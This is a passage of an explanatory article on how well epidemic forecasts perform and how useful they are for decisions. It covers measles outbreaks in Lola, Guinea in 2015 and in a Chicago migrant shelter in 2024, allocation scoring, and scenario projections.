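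The researchers tested the score on forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions two weeks ahead, with 15,000 units of a hypothetical resource to divide among the states. For 3 January 2022, the model with the best WIS had an allocation score of 995, where lower is better. Dividing the units in proportion to population scored 865. The best allocation, with a score of 669, came from a model whose forecasts were generally too low.

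Over 13 weeks, an ensemble of many models averaged 389 and division by population averaged 464. No individual model did better than division by population. However, this result covers only one epidemic wave, and the forecasters didn't know they would be scored this way.

For measles, allocating supplies by population would be an easier baseline for forecasts to beat, because cases can be as concentrated as they were in West Texas in 2025. A fairer baseline would allocate supplies by recent cases or the number of unvaccinated children. The score in its present form also does not apply to vaccine. Gerding and colleagues assume that the resource meets a need without changing it, as hospital beds do, whereas vaccine reduces the number of people who fall ill.

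### Lola, Guinea, in 2015

The measles outbreak in Lola, a prefecture of about 180,000 people, began in January 2015. A national catch-up vaccination campaign planned for 2014 had not reached Lola because of Ebola. By 4 April, health workers had identified 284 measles cases.

The international team that supported them asked university researchers how bad the outbreak might become. *Challenges and Opportunities in Disease Forecasting in Outbreak Settings* explains how the researchers estimated the share of young children who were susceptible:

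- Surveys of vaccination coverage, combined with an assumed 25 percent fall in vaccination during the Ebola epidemic, gave 24 percent (95 percent interval 2 to 65).
- The share of measles patients who had received the vaccine gave 43 percent (15 to 76).
- A TSIR model, fitted to the early cases, gave different answers depending on how contagious measles was assumed to be.

The usual summary, "24 to 43 percent", is the distance between two central estimates and greatly understates the uncertainty.

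The researchers ran the TSIR model with 8, 12 and 18 infections per case in a fully susceptible population. The lowest value, 8, was the pessimistic scenario because if measles is less contagious, more children must be susceptible to explain the same early growth, and those children can still catch it later. Even in the optimistic scenario, the model forecast an average of 657 further cases in N'Zoo, a subprefecture of 15,559 people with unusually good surveillance. Half of the simulations produced between 539 and 759 further cases.

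*Post-Ebola Measles Outbreak in Lola, Guinea, January–June 2015* (Suk, Paez Jimenez and colleagues, 2016) lists 212 reported cases in N'Zoo for the first half of the year, but the forecasting team's data already included 221 by 26 April.

The forecast was so high partly because the early case reports were wrong. When the researchers later reran a more flexible version of the model, it predicted about 508 cases in N'Zoo by 26 April using the original reports, and about 275 using the corrected reports for the same weeks. The interval for the second forecast contained the actual count. Changing the model's time step from two weeks to one also helped, lowering the forecast based on the original reports to 302. But in Gueasso and Gama Berema, two other subprefectures, the corrected reports made the forecasts worse.

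The vaccination campaign explains little of this error. It began on 18 April and reached an estimated 92 percent of its target group, children between six months and about ten years old. Cases had already peaked in late March or early April in all six subprefectures with enough data. Given the delay between infection and rash, nearly everyone with a rash by 26 April must have caught measles before the campaign. The researchers suspect that people changed their behaviour before vaccination began, that surveillance weakened, or both, because no epidemic model could easily reproduce such a sudden fall.

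The campaign matters far more for the second forecast, which used data up to 26 April and so mostly covered the weeks after the campaign. Suk and colleagues say that measuring the campaign's effect would need further modelling.

The vaccine was already in Guinea when the researchers sent the forecast to WHO on 12 April, so the forecast did not start the campaign. The field team still found it useful for understanding how the outbreak might develop and for persuading partners to act. The overestimate probably did no harm, because so many children were unvaccinated that a campaign would have made sense even with 275 expected cases instead of 508.

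### A Chicago shelter in 2024

A one-year-old boy in Chicago's largest shelter for migrants developed a rash on 26 February 2024. The city's health department learned of the case on 4 March and confirmed it on 7 March. Vaccination began the next morning, and within three days staff had given 882 doses. Gressick, Nham and colleagues (2024) report in *Measles Outbreak Associated with a Migrant Shelter* that this brought the share of residents with at least one recorded dose to 93 percent. Staff also went from bed to bed looking for symptoms.

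The outbreak ended with 57 cases: 52 residents, three staff members and two people in the community. Because the shelter had nowhere to isolate patients, 51 of the 57 went to hospital, some only for isolation. A forecast of cases could therefore serve as an approximate forecast of the hospital rooms needed.

Masters, Holmdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Use of a Dynamic Model*, describe how CDC modelled the outbreak as it happened. CDC ran 10,000 random simulations of an SEIR model, kept the 100 closest to the cases so far, and used those to project the rest of the outbreak. It repeated this several times a week. The table shows the projections for residents, of whom 52 eventually had measles:

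| Data up to | Cases so far | Median final size | Middle 50% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 7 | 29 | 20–39 |
| 18 March | 18 | 38 | 31–41 |
| 25 March | 47 | 60 | 57–65 |
| 1 April | 51 | 60 | 58–63 |
| 8 April | 52 | 58 | 56–60 |

All five ranges missed the final count, with the first two too low and the other three too high. On 18 March, the model projected a median of 38 cases for the entire outbreak, but there were already 47 a week later. A hospital that had prepared for 41 cases, the upper end of the range, would have run short of space within days if it had needed to house all the patients at once.

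One reason is that the ranges reflect only chance in who infects whom. The calculations used fixed values for quantities such as contagiousness, although Masters and colleagues acknowledge that these were very uncertain. The model also left out the move of 22 families to a hotel for quarantine, which may have made the later projections too high. These figures come from rerunning the final model on earlier data, so they may differ from what city officials saw at the time. CDC's 2026 training uses three of the five projections to show that forecasts improve with more data, but does not mention that the final count of 52 lay outside all three ranges.

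The researchers also simulated what would have happened with a different response. These simulations start from the first case and do not use the later case counts:

| Mass vaccination | Active case-finding | Chance of 50–99 cases | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | under 1% | 69% |
| From 15 March | None | 28% | 15% |
| From 15 March | From 8 March | 27% | 8% |
| From 8 March | None | 21% | 1% |
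| From 8 March (actual response) | From 8 March | 17% | 1% |
| From 1 March | From 8 March | 2% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from vaccination. Adding case-finding to vaccination on 8 March does not change the 1 percent chance of a very large outbreak, though it makes a medium-sized one less likely. The 69 percent figure assumes that nobody responds for the rest of the outbreak, which is very unlikely in a city with a working health department. A one-week delay, which raises the risk from 1 to 8 percent, is a more realistic comparison.

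The outbreak was larger than about four-fifths of the simulations that included the actual response. That could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the model overestimated how well the response worked.

The campaign began three days before the earliest projection in the table, so the model did not prompt it. The model's estimate that one case would infect 25 others in a fully susceptible shelter later helped the city argue for continued vaccination, including second doses, and for asking staff to prove they were immune. Officials also shared the projections with hospitals and other agencies to help them plan.

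### Forecasts that change the outcome

With no public health response in Chicago, the model's median outbreak was 235 cases, given that an outbreak occurred. If CDC had published that number as its forecast, the forecast would have looked more than four times too high. Conversely, a department might send its contact tracers home because of a reassuring forecast, and the outbreak could then exceed the forecast.

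A scenario projection avoids part of this problem because it is what CDC calls an "if ... then" statement. For example, *The health and economic repercussions of declining MMR coverage* projects a cost of $7.77 billion over five years if vaccination coverage among young children falls by one percentage point a year. The 50 percent interval is $5.56 billion to $11.58 billion. If the warning helps stop the decline, low costs will not prove the projection wrong, because it assumed that the decline would continue.

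A projection that can never be wrong is of little use. To make it testable, a modeller can publish projections for several possible responses before the department chooses one, record what the department does and when, and then compare the outcome with the projection for that response. If vaccination started later than planned, the modeller can rerun the model with the actual dates but must change nothing else.

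This tests only the scenario that happened. A model might correctly predict an outbreak with vaccination and still exaggerate what would have happened without it, for instance by assuming that people mix more than they do. Evidence for the other scenarios has to come from outbreaks elsewhere with slower or weaker responses. Modellers should also check dates before crediting an intervention with a fall in cases, as Lola shows.

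### Wide intervals and unproven influence

A wide forecast interval at least gives officials a reason to keep a reserve, though planners sometimes object that a range such as 700 to 8,000 cases is useless. The Yale study's central estimate for one year at 2025 vaccination rates was 2,181 cases, with a 50 percent interval from 719 to 8,176. Kindergarten coverage barely changed, yet the US count for 2026 had reached 6,943 by 3 December. A budget based only on the central estimate would have covered less than a third of those cases.

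How narrow a prediction interval needs to be depends on the decision. New Mexico's vaccination campaign cost $2.1 million for 21,521 doses, or about $98 each. At that price, Chicago's 882 doses would have cost about $86,000. Preventing an outbreak of 100 cases, at $16,300 each, saves about $1.6 million. Vaccination is therefore worth its cost if the outbreak it prevents had more than about a 5 percent chance of happening. A forecast that put the risk anywhere between 20 and 90 percent would have been precise enough for the city's decision.

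A wide prediction interval is harder to plan with when its two ends call for different actions. If a hospital will need either 5 or 60 extra nurses, hiring 30 would leave it with too many or too few. Its best option may be to pay for the right to call in agency staff, then decide when the next two weeks of data arrive. A narrower interval would make planning easier only if it were calibrated.

Few forecasts have demonstrably changed a decision. Gerding and colleagues looked at studies of influenza, dengue and COVID-19 forecasts and found no explicit connection between how researchers scored a forecast and how anyone used it. Planners may also be able to do much of what a model does by drawing on their own experience. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public health officials forecast two seasonal targets about as well as a traditional computational model.

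The most important decision in both the Lola and Chicago measles responses also came before the forecast or did not depend on it. There is better evidence of influence in South Carolina, where officials kept staffing high over the holidays partly because of nowcasts, but they had other information too.

Proof is lacking partly because few people have tried to measure the effect. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts with the allocations that experts would make without them. A health department could do this at little expense by asking its planners to write down how many staff they would assign next week, showing them the forecast, and letting them revise the number. After a few dozen weeks, it could check whether the revisions had brought staffing closer to what the outbreak required.
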